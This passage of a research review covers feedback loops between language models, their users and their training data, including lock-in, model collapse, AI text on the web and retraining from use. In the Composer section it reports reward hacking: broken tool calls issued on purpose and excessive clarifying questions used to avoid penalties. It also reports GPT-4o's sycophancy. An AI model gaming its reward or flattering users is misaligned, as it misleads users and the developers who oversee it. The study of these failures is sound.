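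Another 50 people then did the task with the network, and on each trial they answered, saw the network's answer and could change their own. Their first answers were "more sad" 50% of the time before they worked with the network and 61% in the last 50 of 300 trials (d = 0.84 for the average over all 300). They gave these answers before seeing the network's, so they had learned its bias rather than copied it. People who saw other participants' answers instead showed no such shift. People who believed that the network was a person reached only 55%, so both the network's more consistent bias and the label "AI" contributed.

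In that experiment the loop ran only once, from people to a network to other people. Nobody trained a second network on the answers of the people who had changed, so the experiment does not show that the bias would keep growing. If the bias did keep growing, users who had adopted it would stop correcting the model, and a developer who trains on corrections would lose the signal that is supposed to remove the bias.

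The influence can also help. In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what share of a cloud of moving dots went to the right. An algorithm that always gave the correct answer reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. One that overestimated by 25 points on average raised their bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points (d = 0.28). Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the two effects were equally large.

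The third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. Of its pictures of financial managers, 85% showed white men. After seeing these pictures, participants picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 38% of the time, compared with 32% before. A control group that saw abstract patterns did not change significantly. Glickman and Sharot did not test whether any of these effects outlast the session.

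### Opinions that follow the text

Jakesch and colleagues asked participants to write about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and the others had an assistant based on GPT-3 that produced arguments either for or against. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good, and people with the critical one were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. The shift in the posts had an effect size of about 0.5 and was larger among people who finished quickly. Those who took four to six minutes still shifted (d = 0.34), so convenience explains only part of the effect.

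Participants gave their own opinion later in the same session. Among those who had written alone, 35% said social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. The effect size was about 0.2 in each direction, less than half the effect on the posts. A developer who treated the posts as evidence of users' opinions would therefore greatly overestimate how far those opinions had moved. Most participants did not notice the slant. Even when the assistant contradicted their view, only 30% found its suggestions unbalanced.

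Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) found the same kind of shift in two further experiments with 2,582 people in total and an analysis fixed in advance, reported in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*. Science Advances published the work in March 2026. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warnings before or after the task did not prevent the shift, and that suggestions changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did. Four of the five researchers on the first study also worked on this one, so it is not an independent replication. According to *Reactive Writers* (2026), researchers still poorly understand how the influence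 unfolds while a person writes.

People's preferences about the assistant can change too. According to a summary in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, a 2026 paper in *Science* by Cheng and others reported that flattering answers made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict, but increased their trust in the AI and their preference for it. Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users in their experiments to rate agreement highly. Cheng's result suggests that real people may also rate it highly.

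### How independent users' data remain

The three effects differ in how strong the evidence is and how long researchers have followed them.

| Effect | Evidence | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Users send the model's text as their own | Direct measurements in experiments, but with suggestions always on offer | As long as people use the assistant |
| Users adopt the model's wording | One randomised experiment, and podcast data for a few dozen words | At least three minutes for individuals; over three years for some words across podcasts, while "delve" reversed |
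| Users' judgement or opinions shift | Several randomised experiments, mostly with small effects and deliberately biased models | Measured within a single session |

Users' data are thus partly real, and how real they are depends on what the developer uses them for. If a user reports that a booking failed or asks about something new, little of the information comes from the assistant, even if the wording does. Ratings of an opinionated or flattering answer are much less independent of the assistant, because the answer may have changed the standard the user judges it by.

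### The lock-in hypothesis

Most of these studies cover only the model's effect on people. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) asked what happens when the model also learns repeatedly from the people it has influenced. They define lock-in as a state in which one set of ideas becomes dominant and stays so while the alternatives fade. They hypothesize that this feedback will eventually lead a population to false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change.

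They first describe the process with a mathematical model of one assistant and N − 1 users, who all try to estimate the same unknown number. Each user repeatedly measures the number, with random errors, and combines the measurements with the assistant's estimate, which gets a weight λ₂. The assistant combines the users' estimates, giving each a weight λ₁. Neither the assistant nor the users correct for the influence of their own earlier estimates on the ones they receive, so they count the same evidence several times.

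Suppose a piece of evidence adds one unit to every user's confidence. The assistant collects λ₁ from each of the N − 1 users, and each user takes back λ₂ times the total. After one round trip, the old evidence counts for (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ units. With 100 users and both weights at 0.1, this product is exactly 1. If the product is 1.1, the original evidence counts for almost 14,000 units after 100 round trips, and new measurements can no longer outweigh it. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group settles on the true value if the product is 1 or below, but never does if it is above 1.

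In this theorem, any value other than the exact truth counts as false. If 100 users make independent errors, these largely cancel, and the group may lock in a value very close to the truth. The result is more worrying if users share an error from the start. The theorem also assumes that people's trust does not fall as the number of users grows, but Qiu and colleagues point out that it usually does. They add that fact-checking and knowledge the AI model did not get from its users work against lock-in.

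They then simulated the process in ordinary language, with 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano as users and another as the assistant. The users started with opinions from a Reddit debating forum on four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the assistant read all the opinions and stated a combined view, and the users, who believed it was an expert, revised their own. Another model placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. On all four topics, opinions converged near 0.1 or 0.9. On one topic they had started balanced around 0.5, where averaging alone would have left them, so some of the drift must come from how GPT-4.1-Nano summarises or revises opinions. The simulated users never received new evidence, so the simulation cannot show whether facts would have changed the consensus.

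### Chat logs around model updates

Qiu and colleagues studied real users' conversations in WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a free website over about a year. They extracted the concepts in the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with general topics at the top and specific ones below. Their measure of diversity is high if two random concepts from users' messages usually lie on distant branches. The main analysis covers the 2.5% of concepts most concerned with morality, politics or religion.

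The website replaced its GPT models with newer versions on known dates. If everything else changes smoothly, a sudden bend in the diversity trend at one of those dates is evidence that the new version caused it. Qiu and colleagues found a downward bend at all three switches for which they had data.

The other results are mixed. Over the whole period, the diversity of these concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users, perhaps because people learned to use the model for more things. At the last of the three switches, only two of six measures of diversity showed a statistically significant drop. The group also followed the 1% most active users, controlling for who they were, their language and other factors. In this analysis, all six measures pointed to less diversity after updates, but again only two were significant, and these did not include the main measure (p = 0.07).

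Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they do not know why the drops occurred. Other events around the same dates may have caused them, which is a general weakness of studies that compare periods. Liu and Shu found that in their monthly Reddit data, a standard test reported a significant break in 10% to 15% of simulated runs where nothing had changed, instead of the expected 5%. Qiu's group used a different test and measure, but the risk of false alarms is similar.

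Even a real effect of the updates would not establish a loop. A new version can differ from the old one in ability, style and what it refuses to discuss, and any of these could change what people ask. In a loop, the effect must come from what the new version learned from users, and WildChat contains no information about what OpenAI trained on. A narrower range of concepts in messages also does not mean that people's beliefs have narrowed, since they may just be using the chatbot for fewer things.

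Qiu and colleagues suggest randomised experiments as the next step. AI companies could run them on their own chatbots and follow users for longer. Researchers outside the companies could use a browser extension that changes a chatbot's answers for only some participants.

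## Observations of the web and of products retrained on their users

Qiu and colleagues could see what people wrote to ChatGPT but not what OpenAI trained on. Most evidence from outside the laboratory has the same gap. Anyone can examine public web pages and query released models, but developers seldom disclose how much model output is in their training data, so researchers have to infer how the pages and the models are connected.

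### How much of the web is AI-written

Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that takes a snapshot of the public web about once a month, is a main source of text for training language models. For the Pew Research Center report *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran an AI-writing detector on 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2021 and July 2026. In the latest snapshot, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release, the figure was 35%. The second figure is less certain because only 10% to 15% of pages have a publication date in their code, and these are not a random selection.

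Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, used the same archive but got a much higher estimate. From 5.1 million pages in many languages, they estimated that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

Both groups used Open Pangram, a classifier trained on labelled examples to tell AI text from human text. It gives each page a score from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI), and Pew counted every page that scored at least 0.2. For English pages, Visokay's group also used Binoculars, which needs no labelled examples and measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models. The group did not use Binoculars for other languages because it recognised only 15% of the AI texts in a test on them.

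Detectors flag some human pages and miss some AI pages. Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages from 2021, when hardly anyone was publishing AI text, so nearly all of those must have been false alarms. If a detector flags a share f of human pages and a share s of AI pages, the true share of AI pages is (flagged share − f)/(s − f). With f at 1%, Pew's flagged share of 10% would match Visokay's 24% only if the detector caught about 39% of AI pages. Missed pages may explain part of the gap, but the two studies also measured slightly different things, because Visokay's group left out pages with less than 500 characters of text and weighted its sample to represent all remaining pages.

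Pew Research Center checked Open Pangram against its developer's commercial detector, and the two agreed on 96% of pages. This is weaker support than it sounds, because most pages are human-written and easy to agree on. Visokay's group also found that a later commercial version was not an independent check, because its errors were too similar to Open Pangram's.

Text edited by AI is harder to recognise than text AI wrote from scratch. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found that the vocabulary of AI-generated documents was two standard deviations more varied than that of human ones, and that simple statistics could separate the two, but AI editing left no such consistent trace. Human writing may also be moving towards the patterns that detectors look for. On pages dated after ChatGPT's release, Pew found that em dashes were about twice as frequent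 in early 2026 as in early 2023. Some of the increase could come from people picking up the habit, as podcast speakers did with "delve", and a detector might then flag their own writing. Visokay's group allowed for detector error rates that change after 2022, but nobody has a collection of recent web pages whose origin is known for certain.

Companies that sell marketing tools have published higher figures. Law (2025), in *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)*, reported that 74.2% of new English-language pages found in April 2025 contained some AI text. Law works for Ahrefs, which was about to sell the detector used in the study. The study took one page from each website, which gives small sites a lot of weight. It counted pages with even a little AI text, and the detector classed only 2.5% of pages as entirely AI. The firm Graphite looked only at articles and found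 that AI-generated and human-written ones had been roughly equal in number since November 2024 (Axios, *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet*, 2025).

| Estimate | Pages | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English-language pages, July 2026 | Significant signs of AI writing or editing | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Those dated after ChatGPT's release | The same | 35% |
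| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, August 2026 | Any AI-generated or AI-edited text, corrected for detector error | About 24% |
| Law | New English-language pages, April 2025 | Any AI text | 74.2% |
| Law | The same | Only AI text | 2.5% |
| Graphite, in Axios | New articles, late 2024 to 2025 | AI-generated articles | About half |

For the theory of mixed loops, the share of AI text among new pages matters more than its share of the whole web. In the accumulate loop of Wang and colleagues, if more than half of the incoming data are real, a simple estimate improves as fast as it would on real data alone. If 35% of new pages contain AI text and the rest are real, the real share is above that threshold. With Law's 74%, the real share would be only 26%, and halving the error would take about 14 times as many rounds instead of four times as many. That calculation is too pessimistic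 about edited pages, since an article that a person researched and a model polished still contains information from outside the model.

Visokay's group ranked websites by how many important sites link to them. AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages from the lowest-ranked sites, such as those of small businesses, and on 11.6% of pages from the highest-ranked sites, such as the Internet Archive. The two lowest of the six ranks accounted for about four fifths of the growth in AI text since 2021. A developer who collects text mainly from well-linked sites therefore probably trains on a smaller share of AI text than the web as a whole contains, but may lose material about obscure subjects that only small sites cover.

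### No documented collapse in a released model

There appears to be no documented case of a released model that collapsed because earlier models wrote part of its training data, although those data certainly include model output. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), for example, describes fine-tuning the company's models on ideal responses written by people or existing models. Newer models have generally kept improving on tests of broad ability, whereas average error rose in the replace experiments. In October 2026, The Irish Times' *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta has reached AI 'frontier'* (2026) reported Meta's claim that its new model, Muse Wonder, beat the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI on some benchmarks.

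Synthetic data could have done some harm despite these gains. Developers change many things between releases, including computing power and training methods, and these improvements could outweigh the harm. Measuring any harm would require training a second model in the same way on data without AI text, and no developer has published such a comparison for a leading model. Released models are also a selected group, because a developer would probably not release a new model that turned out worse than the old one.

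### Why scores can rise while variety falls

Most benchmark questions have one correct answer, and a model scores higher by giving that answer more often. In the earlier temperature example, the probability of the most likely of three outputs rose from 60% to 87.5% in ten rounds. If that output is the correct answer to a question, the model's expected score on the question rises by the same amount. If the three outputs are instead equally good poems written for the same request, the chance that two users get different poems falls from 54% to 22%, which a benchmark of factual questions would not measure. Benchmarks also measure the loss of rare facts poorly, because a loop would lose those facts first and a test with a few hundred questions can include very few of them.

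Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) made the best-known attempt to measure variety in the answers of released models, in *Artificial Hivemind*. They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests that real users had sent to a chatbot, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They used embeddings to measure the similarity between answers, on a scale where identical texts score 1. For 79% of combinations of model and request, the average similarity between the model's answers was above 0.8. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe an iPhone case, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote phrases such as "with bold, eye-catching". When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

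The group's baseline was answers to unrelated requests, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2. That baseline is too low, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and often a format. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and 20% to 32% of those pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs from the original study did so two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Without human answers to the same requests, nobody can tell how much of the effect is unusual.

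Schaeffer's group also collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 models. "River" appeared in 80.5% of them, but the models also used 36 other comparisons, including a pickpocket and a glacier. Much of this variety came from five models that answered with a list of several metaphors, and "river" appeared in 85% of the answers that gave only one. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested, and rewording the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. This matters for collapse because a prompt can bring back an idea that a model rarely uses, but not one it has lost. The group did not test whether each model could produce the full range of metaphors.

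### Whether newer models are more alike

Studies that compare older and newer models reach different conclusions, partly because a model can repeat itself more while becoming less like other models. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compared models from 2024 and 2026 and found that the newer models varied less in their own answers. The distance between models changed significantly on 21 measures and grew on 14 of them. Models moved apart in their vocabulary and in how they ended their answers, but they organised their answers more similarly. Their embeddings also became more similar, so comparing embeddings alone would miss the growing differences.

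This may explain why *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) found the opposite trend. Over three years of releases, answers from different companies' models became steadily more similar, even on a creativity test in which models name the most unexpected uses of an object. The study measured only the distance between embeddings, so its finding may hold for the ideas in the answers but not for their style.

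The evidence for less variety is more consistent within a single model. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models from 2025 wrote news with a narrower range of grammar and vocabulary than older models did, while news written by people stayed as varied as before. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) found that models from 2026 used larger vocabularies than models from 2024, but mostly because they wrote longer texts. It also found that people differ from each other more than models do, and that one person's writing varies more than one model's.

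Here too, diversity in style can differ from diversity in content. *emb-diversity* (2026) compared about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. The average distance between two essays was almost the same in content (0.825 for people and 0.824 for models), but in style it was 0.348 for people and 0.089 for models. In *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025), articles that models wrote by imitating news stories differed more in meaning from human articles on average, but their similarity to one another varied less. Adding AI text to a collection of human text could therefore make the collection more varied at first, even if the AI text itself varies little.

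None of these studies shows that a self-consuming loop caused the narrowing. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) cites two other explanations from earlier research. The first is that training a model to follow instructions and please raters reduces the range of its ideas, which can happen in a single round. The second is that a student model trained on a teacher model's output inherits the teacher's narrowness and can amplify it. This would be one step of a self-consuming chain, and developers do train on other companies' model output. Jiang and colleagues list shared data sources and contamination with synthetic data as possible causes of similarity between models, but they could not test either because companies keep their training data secret. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) suggests that synthetic training data and the effect of models on their users may together form a feedback loop,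 but nobody has observed the whole loop in released models.

### Cursor Tab and the value of saying nothing

Products that learn from their own users offer a more direct view. Dong and colleagues point out that a developer's training servers usually have no access to the environment in which users run a model. But Cursor, which makes a code editor, can record what happens to each piece of code a model proposes, because the editor runs on the programmer's computer.

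The company first used this for Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit while they type. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept the suggestion, or ignores it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain write in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles more than 400 million requests a day, and that the company needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step.

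They describe a simplified version of the reward in which an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If a programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

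The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both models had the same number of opportunities, users accepted about 1% more suggestions in total, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. In that case, almost all of the improvement came from leaving out suggestions users would have rejected. If users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79.

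This benefits programmers, who get fewer interruptions. But when the model shows nothing, nobody learns whether the programmer would have accepted a suggestion. If the model's suggestions in an unusual programming language had a 20% chance of acceptance, it would learn to show nothing there and would then receive little data from which to improve. The training method limits this because it relies on the model varying its behaviour at random, so some suggestions would still appear. Cursor has not published acceptance rates for rare languages or unusual kinds of code, so outsiders cannot check whether this happens.

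### Composer, a model that updates every few hours

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

1. The company collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version of the model and converts the users' reactions into rewards.
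2. It adjusts all of the model's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
3. It runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to check that nothing has become significantly worse.
4. If the results are good, it releases the new version to users, whose reactions start the next cycle.

Composer is one of the clearest commercial examples of a model that learns while in use. Its developer could release nearly five versions a day at its fastest, or more than 140 in a month, which is far more generations than most of the laboratory loops covered. An advantage of this speed is that each update uses data from the model being updated. Jackson and colleagues write that training on an older version's data would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

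The company ran an A/B test, giving some users the new version while others kept the old one. For Composer 1.5, edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3% faster. The post does not give the number of users, the margin of error or the number of updates between the two versions. These modest gains show that retraining on users' reactions can improve a commercial product, at least for a while.

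Jackson and colleagues also report two ways in which Composer learned to earn reward without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the commands the model issues to read files or run programs. The company had been discarding every attempt with an invalid tool call, so those attempts were neither rewarded nor penalized. Composer learned to issue broken tool calls on purpose for tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose that success has a reward of 1, failure has a reward of −1, and the model has a 30% chance of success. An honest attempt then has an expected reward of −0.4, while an attempt with a broken call gets 0. The company fixed the problem by counting broken tool calls as failures. The flaw was in how the company chose which attempts to train on, a step that looked like routine data cleaning.

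The second exploit was less obvious. Part of the reward depended on the model's edits, so the model could not be penalised for code it did not write. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Such questions are useful when a request is unclear, but the reward never discouraged asking too many. Without a correction, the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply. The company noticed the change while monitoring the model and adjusted the reward.

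Kongsilp's shopping assistant also stopped doing its task, though for a different reason, and nobody intervened. Engineers at Cursor did intervene, so the Composer results reflect both the training loop and human supervision.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in this kind of training than in a simulation, because real users who need to get something done will complain. That is plausible for code, which often fails visibly. However, some exploits would make the published measures look better. For example, if a model makes only safe edits and asks questions about the rest, a larger share of its edits should survive. Users also cannot complain about faults they don't notice, such as the hidden booking failures in the experiment by Williams and colleagues.

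Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Version 2.5 started from the same checkpoint, according to *Composer 2.5 Upgrade Improves AI Coding Performance And Long-Running Task Execution* (Chowdhry, 2026). Starting again from another company's model removes any drift that had accumulated in the earlier version's weights. Some influence can still pass from one version to the next, because Cursor uses earlier Composer models to set up and check the training environments for later ones.

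All of these results come from Cursor, which sells the product, and they cover reward, user satisfaction and speed. Cursor publishes no measure of diversity. If Composer had come to solve every problem with the same few libraries and patterns, the figures for surviving edits would not show it. As with the Kaggle programs, a measure of diversity would have to separate the text of the code from the approach to the problem.

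### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

The best-documented failure of a product trained on user feedback is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a behavior called sycophancy, and it encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT every week.

OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In the earlier and shorter *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI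 said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests, which run without users, generally gave good results. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release the model measured sycophancy. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results were positive. The company later called this the wrong decision.

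The A/B test was a weak safeguard because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the training. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between two answers, and how much they used the product. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, training on their ratings produces more flattery, and a test based on their ratings then shows an improvement. Cursor's fixed benchmark avoids this weakness but can catch only the kinds of failure it tests for.

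OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The episode shows one round of drift driven by users rather than a repeated loop. The ratings came from people who had used earlier versions of ChatGPT. A repeated loop would have required OpenAI to train another version on ratings of the flattering one, from users who had perhaps grown used to it, and the rollback prevented that. OpenAI also did not publish an experiment that separated the new signal from the other changes, so its account of the cause is a judgement by people with access to the data. Still, Williams and colleagues had produced the same mechanism with simulated ratings a few months earlier, and the real users' ratings did reward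 agreement.

### Other products that learn from use

Cursor describes its frequent updates as unusual. The models behind the leading chatbots do not change during conversations. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that praising a chatbot for a good answer does not change its weights, and that when a chatbot seems to remember a user, it is using notes stored in a separate database. Oxford Martin AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) also describes Claude and GPT-4 as fixed once released.

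User feedback can still reach the weights of later versions, as it did in the GPT-4o update. OpenAI released five major updates to that model between May 2024 and the end of April 2025, each with new training. Updating a chatbot this way creates a slow loop, with months between generations instead of hours.

No major laboratory appears to have announced that it updates a general chatbot continuously from use, but laboratories face pressure to start. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* argues that laboratories are wasting their most valuable data by not training on what their models encounter in use. It estimates that 30% to 50% of a laboratory's computing power goes to answering users. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic quoted in Transformer, predicted that 2026 would bring a satisfying solution to continual learning, the ability to keep learning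 without losing old skills.

Smaller companies already sell this kind of retraining. Inc. Russia reports that the start-up Trajectory's platform collects data on how well a customer's model performs and automatically retrains the model on that data. Its customers include Harvey and Rogo, which use it to teach models to analyse contracts and value businesses. The founders say that people stay in control of the training. A mistake in a contract analysis or a valuation may take months to come to light, so a user's immediate reaction is a much less reliable measure of quality there than it is for code that fails to run.

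## Which results and remedies apply to a model that learns in service

Only some of the collapse theorems' assumptions hold for a model that learns in service, so none of the theorems exactly describes a product like Composer. Which assumptions hold affects which remedies are worthwhile.

### The assumptions of the collapse results

The replace theorems assume that each model trains only on its predecessor's output. A deployment-time learner comes closer to meeting this assumption than a model trained on web pages, because it usually trains on its own attempts. Users' requests keep the topics varied but don't keep the answers varied. If 1,000 people ask for a birthday poem, the model still trains on poems that it wrote. In the Nature experiment, too, real prompts did not keep the continuations from degrading.

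The curation results are a better guide here than those on pure resampling, which involves no selection, because a judge selects in every round when a model learns in service. In the example with two picture styles, a preference of 1.2 to 1 took 20 rounds to bring the plain style to 97% of the output. Those 20 rounds would take 20 years for a developer who trains one large model a year, and four days for one who releases five updates a day. The four-day figure is too short, because the theorem assumes that each generation fully learns the selected data, and a few hours of training change a model only slightly. If each update moved the odds a tenth as far, the same shift would take about 200 updates, or 40 days.

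The theorems in which a loop avoids collapse require data that the model has not affected. Users' messages are only partly independent of the model, and the developer can't tell to what extent. Nearly every proof also measures error against a fixed distribution. He and colleagues, for example, define collapse by the distance to one set of true parameters. Users of a real product change jobs, tools and opinions, sometimes because of the assistant. A model that moves away from its original data may therefore be getting worse or adapting to changes in its users.

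The limit theorems matter more for a model that learns in service because it goes through so many rounds of training. Under the formula of Seddik and colleagues, nightly training would halve the variety of a model's answers in two weeks on a topic with 20 accepted answers a day, and in about 190 years on a topic with 100,000. Real losses would be slower, because a model also keeps some of what it learned on earlier nights, but rare topics would probably still lose variety much faster than common ones.

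A product that keeps training the same weights may also lose variety in its answers faster than a loop that restarts from one base model. *SIGMA* compares the two designs over 50 generations, using software documentation. After each generation, the model answers the same prompts several times, and a fixed program converts each answer into 384 numbers. The study measures how far the answers spread in each of 384 directions and adds up the logarithms, so the total falls as answers become more alike. It fell by 151 with restarts and by 1,537 when the weights carried over, which means an average direction kept about two thirds of its spread with restarts and less than 2% without them. Liu and Han found no such difference, but their comparison stopped at the fifth generation, and the steep fall in *SIGMA* began around the twentieth. The two studies also trained on different text.

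### Whether the narrowing carries over

Narrowing may well be faster in service than on the web, because the judge reapplies the same preferences before anyone has seen the long-run effect of the last update, each change to the weights carries over into the next update, and rare topics have few examples. General ability need not fall, so a developer may notice the narrowing only by watching particular behaviours, as Cursor did with Composer's clarifying questions.

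But a model in service also has advantages that a closed loop lacks. Users bring tasks that nobody anticipated, such as writing code for a library that came out last week, so the set of possible outputs isn't fixed, unlike in the curation theorems. Someone can check the outcomes of many tasks, and in the shop that Kongsilp simulated, a judge with access to the outcome preserved the gains for a year. Developers also keep their original data and earlier versions of the model, and can go back to either.

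The collapse results apply more to some tasks than to others. A failing program gives the model new material, and the programmer can test the fix. A user can't test advice about a quarrel with a colleague in the same way, and their idea of good advice may come partly from the assistant's earlier answers. New tasks also help only if the model succeeds at some of them, because a judge that accepts only successes leaves failed attempts out of the training data.

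### Keeping the original data

The simplest remedy is to mix some of the original data into every update, which pulls the model back towards what it could do before. The accumulation theorems and the experiments on text support this, at least for average error. In service, it should mainly limit forgetting, so a model that keeps training on telecom conversations should lose less of its skill at them. Kongsilp did not test this, but lists replay balanced across skills as a next step.

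Original data cannot show whether users' present wishes are their own. If users start asking for shorter answers, the developer can't tell from the old conversations whether their work has changed or the assistant has accustomed them to brevity. Old data also make a model slow to follow changes. If what users want moves by one unit per round, a plain average of 100 rounds of data lags 49.5 units behind. In the scheme of He and colleagues, which gives the newest real data a fixed weight w and the previous model's output the rest, the lag is (1 − w)/w. That is 0.6 units at a weight of 0.618 and 9.5 units at 0.095, although each weight is optimal for some ratio of real to synthetic data when the target stays still.

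Xie and Hu suggest limiting the share of synthetic data according to risk. They allow 60% to 90% for low-risk creative work, 30% to 50% for models that follow instructions, and at most 10% for medical, legal or financial reasoning. They give no experimental basis for these numbers. To apply these limits in service, a developer would also have to decide whether an email counts as synthetic if a user drafted it with the assistant and then rewrote it.

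### Checking results from outside

Verification means training only on answers that pass an independent check. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, trained a transformer on 200,000 examples to compute the eigenvalues of small matrices, a problem with a known answer. The model's default answer was within 1% of the truth in 20.2% of cases. When it produced 50 candidates, at least one was that accurate in 60.4% of cases, but the candidate it considered most probable was that accurate in only 19.2%. The model could often produce a good answer but not identify it, so an outside check can find good answers that the model would not select itself.

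They also proved how good the check has to be in a simplified problem with two possible answers and unlimited data. Let p be the share of the model's answers that are wrong, φ the share of right answers that pass the check, and ψ the share of wrong ones that pass. A new model trained on the answers that pass becomes perfect if p is below 1/(1 + ψ/φ), and always wrong if p is above it. p is below this threshold exactly when most of the accepted answers are right, so even a mediocre check can be enough. In their experiments with eigenvalues and news summaries, imperfect checks produced models that outperformed the original. However, a stronger model was not always a better check. When Llama 2 wrote the summaries, selecting them with Llama 3 gave worse results than selecting them with Llama 2 itself.

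The formula can be applied roughly to the customer-service data that Kongsilp collected before any training. In retail, the reaction reader accepted 50% of the successful conversations and 6% of the failed ones, so the formula gives a maximum failure rate of 89%. The larger model was under this limit, failing 82% of retail tasks, but the smaller one was over it at 95%. For airline tasks, the reader accepted 6% of successes and 30% of failures, which lowers the limit to 17%. Both models exceeded it, failing at least 65% of those tasks.

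A fixed check can also become inadequate if the model starts to fail more often. At a failure rate of 82%, about 35% of the retail conversations that the reader accepted would be failures. If training on them raised the failure rate to 90%, more than half would be failures, and the next update would probably make things worse. Meeting the condition does not guarantee success either, since four shopping runs faded even though at least 90% of their lessons were correct.

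Verification works only where someone can establish the truth. A developer can test whether a program runs or whether a booking is in the database, but has no comparable test for good advice. A model trained only on checkable tasks may lose skill at the others. Kongsilp suggests learning from what people do later, such as returning an item or cancelling a booking, which would reveal some outcomes that users couldn't see at the time. The delay is a problem for models that update often. If a shop allows returns for 30 days, a model that updates every five hours could go through about 140 versions before the developer learned of a bad purchase.

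### A judge that the model cannot change

When a model judges its own work, each update also changes the judge. A separate, frozen judge avoids this. In Kongsilp's study, the first reaction reader correctly read 82.6% of a fixed set of reactions on day 0 and 82.8% on day 14, while the assistant it judged changed every night.

Freezing a judge also keeps its errors, including its reliance on reactions from customers who cannot see the outcome. New kinds of tasks cause further errors. Kongsilp retrained the second reader nine times, each time leaving out one type of task, and then tested it on reactions from that type. It misclassified 0.5% to 8.1% of the negative reactions as approval, and did worst on booking and ordering. A frozen judge also reflects how people reacted when the developer collected its training data. If users later become more polite to assistants, or stop complaining because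 complaints never helped, its readings will go out of date.

A model can also learn to exploit a judge that never changes, as Composer exploited its reward. One defence is to let the judge abstain. Kongsilp recommends trusting a user's verdict only if the user could check the result. These restrictions leave the model with fewer examples to learn from. In the shop, the strictest reader let the assistant learn from only 10% to 13% of its successful attempts.

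### Detecting generated text

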